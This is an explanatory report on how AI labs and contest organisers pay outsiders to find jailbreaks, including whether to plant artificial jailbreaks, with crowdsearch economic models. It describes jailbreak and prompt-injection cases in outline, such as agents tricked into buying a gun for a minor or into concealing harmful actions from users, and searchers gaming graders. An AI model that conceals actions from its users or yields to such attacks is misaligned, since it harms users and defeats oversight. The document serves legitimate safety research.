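# Paying for AI jailbreak reports: planted jailbreaks, limited budgets and AI-assisted searchers

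## What jailbreak bounties pay for and why someone would plant a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The companies that build the most capable models (labs, for short) pay outsiders, through standing offers and contests, to find jailbreaks and report them privately, so that staff can repair the safeguards before someone malicious finds the same flaw. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, the economists Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) proposed that the organiser of such a scheme also insert a flaw on purpose and pay whoever finds it. Their paper is about bugs in ordinary software, and some of what holds there may not hold for jailbreaks.

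### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests, and it may add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read exchanges with the model and block dangerous ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to get past such safeguards.

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot that may discuss the books but must never reveal an ending. A reader asks who killed the colonel, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The reader then asks for a letter in which the murderer apologises to the colonel's widow, and the chatbot writes one and signs it with the murderer's name. That second request is a jailbreak. If it works only because of something peculiar to this novel, it is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many forbidden questions, as this one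 would be if asking for an apology letter revealed the ending of every book in the catalogue.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* makes much the same distinction and pays for universal jailbreaks. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps, and a technique that gets an attacker one answer may fail on the next question. To test for breadth, labs write a fixed set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered two and a half times as much for one prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions as for a set of prompts that together did the same.

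Many jailbreaks are worth nothing to a lab. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it left jailbreaks to separate private campaigns. It said it would not pay, for example, for jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return facts anyone could find with a search engine.

### Why labs pay outsiders

Anthropic began offering money for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, reasoning in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that safety methods have to advance as quickly as the models do. Its current programme also aims to continually check safeguards already in use, test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks, and give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

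Outsiders also bring talent that a lab would be unlikely to recruit. The Arena is an online platform where people compete to break AI models' safeguards. The best performer on its original version was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### From a report to a payment

Suppose a searcher, meaning a person or team that decides whether to spend effort looking for jailbreaks, applies to Anthropic's programme. The programme runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such schemes for many companies. If Anthropic accepts the application, the searcher signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives the list of forbidden questions and free access to a copy of the model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. The searcher then works, perhaps for weeks, and eventually has something to submit.

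According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, an automatic message first confirms receipt of a report. Analysts from HackerOne or the customer then triage the report, checking whether it is valid, new and serious. The guide allows two to four business days for triage and four to ten more for the customer's own review, although HackerOne labels these times as placeholders. The customer decides on an award, fixes the weakness, and may later agree to let the searcher publish. Anthropic has stricter rules on publication and forbids participants from revealing even a repaired jailbreak without permission.

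Checking whether a jailbreak report is valid can be harder than it sounds, because the report is mostly text that somebody says a model produced. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. The rest contained general information that was already public.

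Seriousness is harder to judge. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are, and makes the final decision itself. For jailbreaks that help with hacking, it published a draft severity scale in July 2026. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If it scores zero on the first of these, the assessment ends. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. The scale is a proposal, and Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that AI companies lack a consistent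 way to evaluate jailbreaks and respond to them. Searchers therefore start work without knowing exactly how the lab will value what they find.

Under HackerOne's guide, a weakness must be previously unknown to qualify for payment. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the labels staff can use to close a report, and "Duplicate" covers any issue the customer already knew about, whether or not another searcher had reported it. A lab already knows about any flaw it planted, so under the ordinary rules staff would close a report of that flaw as a duplicate and the finder would get nothing. A lab that plants a flaw therefore has to write a separate payment rule.

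### Bounties and tournaments

The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes are bounties, which are standing offers to pay for each qualifying finding. If nobody finds anything, the lab pays nothing. The rules may narrow the offer, as when OpenAI reserved the main prize in its GPT-5.5 programme for the first universal jailbreak. Anyone who came second with an equally good one would be paid only at OpenAI's discretion. In July OpenAI (2026) made that bounty a continuing private programme that will move to newer models as the company releases them.

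A tournament runs for a fixed period, and the organiser divides a prize pool among contestants by rank or score. Gray Swan, the security company behind the Arena, opened one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, by hiding instructions in web pages and other material the agents would read. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

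In a bounty, the searcher bears the risk that there is nothing to find. A tournament that pays by rank has a winner even if every entry is mediocre, so a contestant's main risk is that others will do better.

### The searcher who expects to find nothing

A serious searcher spends time and money and gives up other opportunities. For software, Gersbach and colleagues count the hours spent understanding the code, the work of building an environment in which to attack it, and what the searcher could have earned in another programme. They allow for people who enjoy searching enough to do it for its own sake. Everyone else has to weigh what they give up against the chance of being paid.

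Those odds can be poor. In an early test, Anthropic challenged outsiders to get past a prototype set of classifiers and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives bounty results for a series of later designs. Against the oldest, searchers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight target questions, and they reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. Against the next design they found one, which took 100 hours. In an estimated 1,736 hours against the final design, they found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The 27- and 100-hour figures cover only people who succeeded, so they understate how long a newcomer should expect to search. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that more than 1,000 hours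 of outside searching had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

A capable person who reads such results may sensibly decide to do something else. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking too if the company didn't work hard to keep people engaged. Fredrikson attributes the decline to the technical skill now needed to attack agents. That is a different obstacle from poor odds, but both would discourage the same people.

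A bigger prize is the obvious remedy, but a lab cannot raise prizes without limit because it has to be able to pay every prize it has promised, including prizes for weaknesses that may not exist. The promised budget is the largest sum of prizes the lab may promise, whether or not it ever pays them out. It can be far larger than the expected payout, which weights each prize by the probability that the lab has to pay it. A large prize for a jailbreak that probably doesn't exist uses up a lot of the promised budget, but it costs little on average and attracts few searchers. A promised budget is binding when it is too small to attract as many searchers as the lab would choose if it had no cap.

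### What planting a jailbreak means

A model can now contain two kinds of jailbreak. A new jailbreak is a real weakness that the lab did not know about, which Gersbach and colleagues would call an "organic bug". A planted jailbreak, their "artificial bug", is a weakness that the lab inserts on purpose and pays for when someone finds it. The lab knows exactly what the planted jailbreak is, while searchers know only that it exists and the reward for finding it.

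The publisher from the earlier example could write the ending of a novel it will never sell, and train the chatbot to disclose that ending in response to one unusual kind of request. When a reader reports the trick, the publisher learns nothing new but still pays. Gersbach and colleagues write that artificial bugs have "no inherent value" to the organiser. They are useful because they can attract searchers who would otherwise stay away because they may well find nothing. Taking part can become worthwhile if there is certain to be a target that carries a prize and that a competent person has a fair chance of finding. While looking for it, a searcher may also come across a new jailbreak.

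That last step relies on the paper's assumption that a person who decides to search has a chance of finding each bug in the system, organic or artificial. This is plausible for software, where one reading of the code may turn up either kind. With a language model, its plausibility depends on what the planted jailbreak looks like, because a searcher could learn to look for similar jailbreaks and try little else.

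Gersbach and colleagues mention that finds of an artificial bug could also give a company some idea of how many people were searching, which it often cannot tell when it receives no reports. Labs have reason to want this information, because an empty result can come from strong safeguards or from too little searching. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak against one intermediate design, but expert testers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

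### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether planting a jailbreak "works" runs together three different things:

1. Does planting raise the prize for a new jailbreak?
2. Does planting raise a searcher's expected gain from searching?
3. Does planting raise the chance that somebody finds a new jailbreak?

The lab sets the prize for a new jailbreak in the rules, and the money for a planted jailbreak may have to come out of the same promised budget. A searcher's expected gain depends on every prize on offer, the odds of finding each target, and how many rivals are after the same money. The chance that somebody finds a new jailbreak depends on how many people search and where they direct their effort. Prizes affect that chance only through what people decide to do. The three questions can therefore have different answers within one programme, and evidence that settles one may be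 little help with the others. A lab that wants safer models cares most about the chance of finding a new jailbreak and what it pays for that chance.

The organiser first has to choose between an open bounty, an invited one and a tournament. It then has to predict how many people will search for a given prize, which a formal model can help with, and use that forecast to test whether its budget is binding. It makes sense to decide whether to plant a jailbreak, and how to divide the prize money between the planted one and any new ones, only after that test. If the organiser plants one, engineers have to build a jailbreak that cannot do harm and that the lab can later prove was there from the start. The organiser also has to redo the forecast for AI-assisted searchers, who use AI models to look for weaknesses, write reports, or both. Their search costs and odds of success may be very different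 from those of people working by hand, and they can send in reports far faster than triage staff can read them.

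## Choosing between an open bounty, an invited bounty and a tournament

An organiser can accept jailbreak reports from anyone (an open bounty), only from searchers it has vetted (an invited bounty), or through a contest with a closing date (a tournament). The choice determines who sees the safeguards, what searchers may publish, whether they race each other, and how sure they can be of getting paid. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for universal jailbreaks through programmes that searchers must apply to join. Their open bounties cover other kinds of flaw, and the biggest recent public contests have focused on AI agents.

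### What the labs pay for

OpenAI runs both a closed bounty and an open one. The closed bounty covers biology. It began in April 2026, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and applied only to the version in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's application for programmers. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July, it raised the reward to $50,000 and moved the target to GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI may also make smaller awards for partial success. Everyone admitted signs a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April terms covered all prompts, answers and correspondence.

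OpenAI's open bounty, the Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026, pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Anyone can report, for instance, that text on a web page takes control of a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a definite fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that it leaves out forbidden content because such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". An engineer can usually patch a faulty line of code, but repairing a jailbreak may mean retraining a classifier, which may then block more innocent requests.

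Ordinary software flaws also pay better. OpenAI's separate security bounty now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times its top reward for a jailbreak.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreak reports in August 2024 (HackerOne, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*) and up to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By May 2026 it was paying up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that drew out detailed answers about biological threats. Searchers had to apply for all three. In May 2026 Anthropic also opened a security bounty to the public, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026), but the jailbreak programme stayed closed. Anthropic also takes reports of universal jailbreaks already circulating in public but, according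 to the Forum post, did not promise to pay for them.

For about a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a demonstration model guarded by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and contestants had to beat them all with one jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks* gives the top reward as $20,000. By Anthropic's count, 339 active participants made more than 300,000 attempts. The safeguards held for five days, and then four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a true universal jailbreak.

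An invited group had spent two months on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence that crowds search better than invited experts, because the invited group faced ten questions instead of eight, and a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's site.

Most other large developers don't pay for jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as an AI system leaking a user's private email, but it excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, according to the Forum post. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found the same exclusion. It also found that Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security flaws, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu had no bounty for universal jailbreaks.

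Some of these companies do put models or defences up for attack in contests. From December 2024 to February 2025, Microsoft ran one on prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the material an AI system reads. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) says the aim was to improve defences and raise awareness of the technique. Amazon and xAI have had models attacked in the tournaments described next.

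### Tournaments on the Arena

Gray Swan held a contest on its Arena platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Contestants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 invented situations. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant that had information showing its user was 14, and the contestant had to make it buy a gun. The shop and the other tools were simulated. AI judges ruled on each entry immediately, and government experts heard appeals.

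*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to jailbreak AI models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour. The sponsors paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attempt.

In a later, stricter contest, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants competed for a $40,000 pool, making 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a steady rate until the end, so the contest closed well before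 participants ran out of attacks.

Gray Swan hid the models' names in both contests. In the later one, it also shuffled the models' order for each participant, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. This makes it possible to compare different companies' safeguards, which no lab can do with its own bounty.

The relaunched Arena's first contest has a $300,000 pool and is the largest yet, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. In 2025 contestants had to write every attack by hand, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Kahn reports that the new rules require a human to operate each AI agent being tested. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

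| Programme | Target | Who may enter | Top reward | What counts as success | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Biology safeguards, GPT-5.6 onwards | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | GPT-5.5, since 27 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agents, accounts, company secrets | Anyone | $7,500 | Harmful, repeatable flaw | Jailbreaks |
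| Anthropic, Model Safety | Classifiers on its latest model | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | New universal jailbreak with detailed answers on biological threats | Ordinary software flaws |
| Google, AI bounty | AI products | Anyone | $20,000 | Rogue actions, data leaks and similar harm | Jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan, March 2025 | 22 models acting as agents | Anyone who registers | Share of $171,800 | Agent breaks its rules | Automated tools |
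| Gray Swan, October 2026 | AI agents | Anyone who registers | Share of $300,000 | Hidden instructions hijack the agent | Agents left to run unattended |

### Why an organiser might limit entry

In *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), a classic model of research tournaments, the economist Curtis Taylor concluded that letting everyone enter is not the best policy, even though the sponsor pays only the winner. In the model, contestants pay for one attempt after another until a deadline. Each attempt produces something of random quality, and whoever holds the best result at the end takes a prize that the sponsor fixed in advance. A contestant stops once its best result is good enough that another attempt isn't worth the cost. Every extra rival makes another attempt less likely to win the prize, so everyone stops sooner.

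A simpler model, the lottery contest that Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, gives a feel for the size of the effect. Each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everything the contestants spend. If n identical people compete for a prize P, each of them spends P(n − 1)/n² in equilibrium. For a prize of $100,000:

- 2 contestants spend $25,000 each, or $50,000 together;
- 10 contestants spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 together;
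- 100 contestants spend $990 each, or $99,000 together.

As more people enter, total effort rises but each person's effort falls sharply. That suits an organiser who wants thousands of quick, varied attacks, as in the Arena contests. A universal jailbreak, however, may need one person to work at it for a long time. If an hour of a searcher's time is worth $50, $990 buys about 20 hours. Active participants in Anthropic's first invited round averaged about 26 hours each, by the estimates in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

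The labs give a more practical reason for limiting entry. Anthropic said its 2025 round was by invitation so that staff could answer submissions promptly. A small field may still have the effect Taylor described, but only if the people admitted search. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied to its first round, and about 183 became active, according to Sharma and colleagues. People counted as active after only 15 queries and three blocked attempts. An organiser who wants 50 serious searchers should therefore invite many more than 50.

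### One large prize or many small ones

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) examines how an organiser should divide a fixed prize fund to get the most total effort from contestants who differ in ability and each know only their own. A second prize gives middling contestants more reason to try, but the strongest try less hard because they lose less by coming second.

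The best way to split a tournament's prize money depends on whether each extra hour of work is a greater burden on a contestant than the one before. If not, the organiser should put all the money into first prize. If so, several prizes may do better, because a bigger first prize draws little extra effort from people who are already working hard. The second case seems more realistic for people who search in the evenings after work, since they lose more sleep to the tenth hour in a week than to the first.

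Gray Swan spread its 2025 prizes widely:

- $86,000 went to leaderboards for breaking the most behaviours, with prizes for the top 40 contestants in each of the first two weekly waves, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall.
- $45,000 was for sharing out equally among successful attacks.
- $25,800 was for bonuses of $300, each for the first person to break every behaviour in a wave on one model.
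- $10,000 rewarded people who found harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.
- $5,000 was for newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed.

The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. With so many ways to win something, beginners had a reason to enter even if they had no hope of beating the experts. But Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results.

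In Moldovanu and Sela's model, the organiser cares about total effort. A lab looking for a single universal jailbreak instead wants the best searcher to persist, which is an argument for a large top prize even if it discourages some searchers from entering. Spreading the prize money widely makes more sense when the organiser is collecting attacks in bulk, as in the 2025 contest, which supplied 4,700 attacks for a permanent test of new models.

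### Who carries the risk of an empty search

In a tournament the organiser knows roughly what it will spend, whatever the contestants find. For example, Gray Swan's 2025 pool included $15,000 for the first two waves, to be divided equally among all successful attacks. Each success was worth $5 if there were 3,000 of them, and $1 if there were 15,000, the most that would count. The sponsors would pay the same total either way, even if the attacks taught them nothing. Only a few items, such as the $300 bonuses, could go unclaimed like a bounty.

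A bounty fixes the price of each finding but leaves the total cost uncertain. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will claim a $50,000 reward, it costs the lab $5,000 on average, but the lab must still have $50,000 available. OpenAI's April rule promised the main prize only to the first finder, so OpenAI would have to pay it at most once. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so three different ones could cost it $105,000.

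A searcher working for a bounty also risks the lab deciding that the finding isn't good enough. Anthropic reserves the right to judge jailbreaks at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI's partial awards are also discretionary. Taylor began from the problem that a sponsor often cannot write an enforceable contract for research, because no court could verify how good the result was. A tournament avoids this problem by fixing the prize in advance. The sponsor has to give the money to somebody, so it gains nothing by calling every entry poor. In the 2025 Arena, contestants could also appeal the AI judges' decisions to experts from the British and American institutes, who were not selling any of the models.

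### Levels and partial awards as a substitute for planting

A planted jailbreak is meant to reassure searchers that there is something to find. Partial awards can provide some of the same reassurance without a planted jailbreak.

Anthropic's first invited round paid for partial success. Of its ten questions, the hardest was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model with no safeguards. They scaled the payment to the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, searchers could also learn which answers had passed and try once more. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. That comes to about $20 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours of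 searching. Few experts would work for that rate, but an all-or-nothing bounty would have paid them nothing.

Partial awards also provide information. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set the goal at a single universal jailbreak, arguing that a technique that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. A planted jailbreak would not reveal such gaps.

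Searchers look for whatever earns the award, and many of the best-scoring reports in Anthropic's first round exploited the grading. Some searchers reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write answers so long that they gained points through length alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system.

Levels work in a similar way to partial awards, since a contestant who has passed three of eight knows that progress is possible, but they are weaker if only the last level pays. Neither lets a lab promise that a prize can be won, because even an easy level may have no jailbreak. A lab that plants a jailbreak can make that promise, and can also choose roughly how hard the jailbreak will be to find.

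None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gray Swan rules or announcements cited here mentions a planted jailbreak. A lab could have planted one secretly, for instance to check whether searchers were paying attention, but it would not have attracted anyone who didn't know about it. The closest available evidence from AI programmes is therefore their experience with partial awards, which is indirect.

### The argument over closed programmes

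Critics of invited bounties say that labs turn away useful people and hide what happens inside the programs. The Forum post proposes a lower bar to entry, or at least a clear route in for people without a track record. It suggests a trial environment where applicants under a non-disclosure agreement could attack a model and explain their strategy. An AI model would grade the attempts to save staff time. The post also recommends that labs publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with reasons.

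The post's best evidence comes from OpenAI's open safety bounty, which had rewarded six findings when the post appeared. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, strong safeguards are the most likely explanation. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been defining success narrowly to save money. Outsiders, including searchers deciding whether to spend a month on such a programme, cannot tell which explanation is right.

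Confidentiality also makes a bounty less attractive to searchers. Anthropic lets them say that they took part but bans them from describing jailbreaks, so someone who fails to win the money has no work to show an employer. Arena contestants get a place on a public leaderboard, and in 2025 they could publish their attacks 30 days after the contest ended. A closed bounty may therefore have to pay more to attract the same person.

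The safety case for vetting is strongest when participants receive something dangerous. Anthropic gives searchers its list of forbidden questions and sometimes access to unreleased defences. Gray Swan also runs private contests for labs, open only to vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. According to Kahn, some of these contests use models with no safeguards. For its first round, Anthropic selected applicants partly for "demonstrated ethical judgment", which organisers cannot check through an open sign-up form.

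Good evidence also supports keeping jailbreaks themselves secret. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to models from several companies. A jailbreak that one lab has fixed may therefore still work on another lab's models. For this reason, the researchers published only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. None of the 95 worked on any closed model. They gave each lab the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with the British and American government institutes.

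That evidence does not justify secrecy about everything else. A lab could, without helping an attacker, publish how many reports it received, how many it paid for and how much it paid. Applicants would then have some idea of their odds.

Opening up entry is harder and has been slow. In August 2024 Anthropic said it would start by invitation and planned to expand more broadly later. Apart from the challenge of February 2025, people have still had to apply to join its jailbreak bounty. The new Arena offers one way around this problem. It runs beginners' challenges between the big contests and gives certificates to people who complete its training, and Gray Swan invites top performers to work on real tests for clients. A lab with a dangerous target could recruit the same way, by running an open contest on a harmless task and inviting the people who did best.

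## Predicting how many people will search for a given prize

If a lab doubles its prize for a universal jailbreak, it won't necessarily attract twice as many searchers. Each person's chance of winning depends on how many others search, and the others are making the same calculation. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents a model that solves for everyone's decision at once. The model has no planted targets, which Gersbach and colleagues added in their 2024 paper. The 2023 paper discusses patents, open scientific problems, software bugs and Bitcoin mining. It does not apply the model to jailbreaks, and some of the model's assumptions fit them poorly.

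### Who decides to search

In the model, an organiser invites n people to look for one new jailbreak and offers a single prize, V. Each person chooses whether to search. Searching costs c and gives the searcher a probability q of finding the jailbreak, independently of everyone else. If several people find it, the organiser gives the prize to one of them at random, which reasonably approximates paying whoever reports first.

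People know their own search cost and how costs vary across the group, but not what any other person's cost is. The model describes this variation with a distribution F, where F(c) is the probability that a person's cost is c or less. The model also simplifies the choice to search into a yes-or-no decision, which Gersbach and colleagues defend by arguing that entering a search typically has a large fixed cost and that in many searches the people who enter give it their full effort.

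A searcher's chance of winning depends on q and on the rivals, but not on the searcher's own cost. So if searching is worthwhile for somebody whose cost is $8,000, it is also worthwhile for anybody whose cost is lower. Everyone therefore searches if their cost is at or below some cutoff ĉ, and otherwise stays out. Under the paper's conditions, everyone has the same cutoff, which can be found in three steps. Here F is short for F(ĉ), the probability that an invited person searches.

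1. Each invited person finds the jailbreak with probability qF. All n of them fail with probability (1 − qF)^n, so the probability that somebody succeeds is P = 1 − (1 − qF)^n.
2. The organiser pays the prize with probability P. Before people learn their costs, each has an equal chance, P/n, of receiving it. They can receive it only if they search, which happens with probability F, so a person who does search wins with probability P/(nF). This is the probability of success divided by the expected number of searchers.
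3. Somebody whose cost is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between searching and staying out. The cutoff therefore equals the prize times the chance of winning it: ĉ = V × P/(nF).

One of the paper's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars, shows how the last equation works. The prize is $40,000, q is one half, and ten people are invited, with costs spread evenly between $10,000 and $50,000. If everyone with a cost up to $20,000 planned to search, there would be 2.5 searchers on average, a quarter of the group. Somebody would succeed with probability 0.74, so each searcher would win with probability 0.74/2.5, or about 0.29, and would expect to win about $11,800. People with costs near $20,000 would therefore expect to lose money and drop out, which would improve the odds for the rest. The two sides of the equation balance at a cutoff of about $15,100, where 1.3 of the ten people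 search on average and the chance that anyone finds the jailbreak is 48%.

A larger prize or an easier target raises both the cutoff and the chance of success. If the target is too hard for the prize, nobody searches. Even a person with no rivals expects to win only qV, so qV must exceed the lowest cost in the group for anyone to search.

The basic model also assumes that there is a jailbreak to find. Gersbach and colleagues show how to relax this assumption by multiplying the prize by the expected number of jailbreaks of that kind. If there were only an even chance that the jailbreak existed, the $40,000 prize would be worth the same to searchers as a $20,000 prize for a jailbreak that certainly existed. Nobody would then search, because even a person with no rivals could expect to win only $10,000, which is the lowest search cost in the group. When there are several kinds of jailbreak,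 searchers add up what they expect to win from each, and a planted jailbreak will be included as one of these kinds.

### Why inviting more people can backfire

Inviting more people gives the organiser more potential searchers, but each expects more competition, so the cutoff falls and each is less likely to search. Economists call this crowding out, and it sometimes outweighs the gain from having more potential searchers.

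In the clearest example from Gersbach and colleagues, anyone who searches finds the target (q = 1), the prize is 1, and search costs lie between 0 and 1 with distribution F(c) = c^20. Nearly everyone's cost is therefore close to the prize, and only about one person in eight has a cost below 0.9.

| People invited | Cutoff cost | Chance that each searches | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9151 | 17% | 0.3106 |
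| 3 | 0.8951 | 11% | 0.2924 |
| 4 | 0.8828 | 8% | 0.2917 |
| 5 | 0.8739 | 7% | 0.2948 |
| 6 | 0.8669 | 6% | 0.2989 |

Going from two people to four lowers the cutoff by less than 4%. Because so many costs lie just below the prize, that small change halves each person's chance of searching. At least one person is slightly less likely to search when there are four people with an 8% chance each than when there are two with a 17% chance each. The chance of success starts to rise again with the fifth invitation, but slowly. By the same equations, it would be about 31.5% with ten people, barely better than with two.

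A very generous prize can have a similar effect. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the prize is 1.999, two invited people will both almost always search, and success is nearly certain. With four people, the probability of success falls to 0.9923, a drop few organisers would notice.

In both examples, everyone who searches finds the target (q = 1). The paper proves that when q is low enough, inviting more people never reduces the chance of success, because a rival who probably won't find anything does little to deter others from searching. The threshold depends on how tightly costs are clustered. The paper's condition holds when q is below about 0.09 for the costs in the table, and below about 0.7 for costs spread evenly from zero.

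Universal jailbreaks of well-protected models are probably hard enough to find that inviting more people would not make success less likely. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first invited round found one. Organisers of such bounties still have good reasons to limit entry, such as security and staff time.

The model may still overrate a large crowd because it assumes that people succeed or fail independently. Many people who attack language models start from the same published techniques, and if those techniques fail for the first fifty searchers, they will probably fail for the next fifty too.

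In ordinary software bounties, several people often find the same flaw, and crowding has reduced what searchers earn. Zrahia and colleagues studied records from Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, and summarised the results for CEPR, a network of economists. They compared the March-to-May periods of 2017 to 2021. When the pandemic began in 2020, many more people started looking for bugs, while the number of programmes grew only slightly. Presumably the new searchers had lost work or were on leave. The chance of being paid for a valid report fell from a little over one in three in 2019 to about one in six. Most of the extra valid reports were duplicates, which earn nothing.

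This supports the part of the model in which rivals reduce a searcher's expected winnings. It doesn't show that a crowd can make success less likely, because the total number of valid reports rose sharply. The newcomers also had less to give up than usual, which is why many of them searched despite the worse odds.

### What an unlimited crowd can find

Suppose the organiser in the $40,000 example keeps sending invitations, drawing on people with the same range of costs.

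| People invited | Cutoff cost | Expected number of searchers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,100 | 1.3 | 48% |
| 100 | $11,100 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 1,000 | $10,100 | 3.1 | 79% |
| No limit | $10,000 | 3.2 | 80% |

Most of the increase in the number of searchers comes from the first hundred invitations. As more people are invited, the cutoff falls towards $10,000, the lowest cost anyone has, and eventually only people with costs close to that take part. Nobody will search if they expect to win less than their costs, so a $40,000 prize could support at most four searchers on average, even if success were certain.

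Gersbach and colleagues show how to find the limit exactly. In an unlimited crowd, the expected number of searchers, κ, solves c_min = V × (1 − e^(−qκ))/κ, where c_min is the lowest cost. This is the earlier equation, with 1 − e^(−qκ) now the chance of success. In the example, κ is 3.188 and the chance of success is 0.797. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that people search and find nothing, but about 4 percentage points are the chance that nobody searches, since each of the thousands invited may conclude that somebody else will.

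A larger prize can close that gap, although inviting more people cannot. By the same formula, doubling the prize to $80,000 would raise the expected number of searchers to 7.8 and the chance of success to 98%.

People willing to search without pay could also close the gap. If the lowest search costs are zero, success approaches certainty as more people are invited. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that people who care about reputation or enjoy the work might have costs this low. With costs spread evenly from zero to $40,000, inviting a hundred people would raise the chance of success to 99%, compared with 74% in the table. This assumes that people who search for fun are as good at it as everyone else. If they have almost no chance of finding a universal jailbreak, inviting thousands of them may not help much.

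Anthropic's first round paid only about $20 per hour of searching, which suggests that some jailbreak searchers accept less than a strict calculation would require. Some may have enjoyed the work or wanted the experience, and others may have overestimated their chance of winning the full $15,000.

### One prize or several

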